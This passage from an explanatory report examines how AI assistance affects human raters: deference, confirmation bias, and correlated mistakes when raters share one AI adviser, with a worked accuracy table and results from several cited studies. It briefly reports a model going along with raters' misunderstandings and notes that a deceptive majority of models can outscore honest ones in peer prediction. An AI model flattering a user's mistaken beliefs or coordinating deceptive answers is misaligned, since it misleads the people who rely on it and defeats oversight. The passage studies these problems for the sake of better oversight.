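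Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did. Beck and colleagues couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the result. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. The experiment had no group that saw the same figures attributed to other people, so it can't show whether the AI label itself made participants more trusting.

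A rater's confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, can also distort the help an AI gives. Bowman and colleagues found that their model sometimes went along with participants' misunderstandings. A rater who leans towards answer A might ask why the two drugs are safe together and receive a reassuring explanation. Independent peer labels aren't distorted in this way, because they don't depend on how the rater phrases a question. The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates began with no strong opinion, so the debates didn't test whether an opponent's arguments can overcome one.

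Raters who make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer defer to it less, though they are still prone to confirmation bias. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people working with an AI did worse if it presented its answer and reasoning before they had tried the problem themselves.

### When raters share the same AI adviser

Raters who see the same AI verdict can make the same mistake even if they never see one another's labels. Suppose five raters are each right 75% of the time when working alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. All five then see the verdict of an AI system that is right 88% of the time. Each rater adopts the verdict 80% of the time and otherwise relies on their own judgment.

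| | Without the AI verdict | With the AI verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average rater right | 75% | 85% |
| Majority right | 90% | 88% |
| All five agree on the wrong label | 0.1% | 5% |

Each rater becomes more accurate but the vote becomes slightly less accurate, as happens when raters judge in turn and copy one another. Real raters already share some mistakes, so their unaided vote would be less than 90% accurate and the AI might still improve it. Even then, their agreement would be misleading, because they may all be agreeing with the same AI suggestion. Beck and colleagues raise this problem with studies that measure the quality of AI-assisted labels by how often people agree.

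Asking the AI several times doesn't solve this. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict, which was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. By subtraction, more than half of those mistakes were on sentences where over 62% of the usable runs had given the same wrong verdict. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that a second defender from the same model didn't help the judge as much as a critic did. Models from different companies may make less similar mistakes, but they learn from much of the same public text and could repeat the same popular errors. In peer prediction among models, answers from a deceptive majority can outscore honest ones.

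None of these experiments compared how often people make the same mistakes as each other with how often models do. Jain and colleagues found, however, that their raters and AI system made partly different mistakes. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time, about 11 percentage points more often than the AI. Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

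When the raters could see the AI's search results and quotations, the accuracy of their majority vote on those sentences reached 84.5%, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of this improvement probably came from practice, since many of the raters could have taken part before. In the later round, combining the AI's verdicts with votes from experienced raters who worked without help gave 90.3% accuracy.

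The raters in that scheme used AI evidence and the developer pooled their labels, but no rater saw a peer's judgement. Lu and colleagues showed people both kinds of label without reasons, and overall accuracy didn't improve. For an AI critique of a technical answer, showing what peers had checked might be more useful. For example, a rater could see that five people had looked up the claim about verapamil and four had found a supporting source, with links to what they found.
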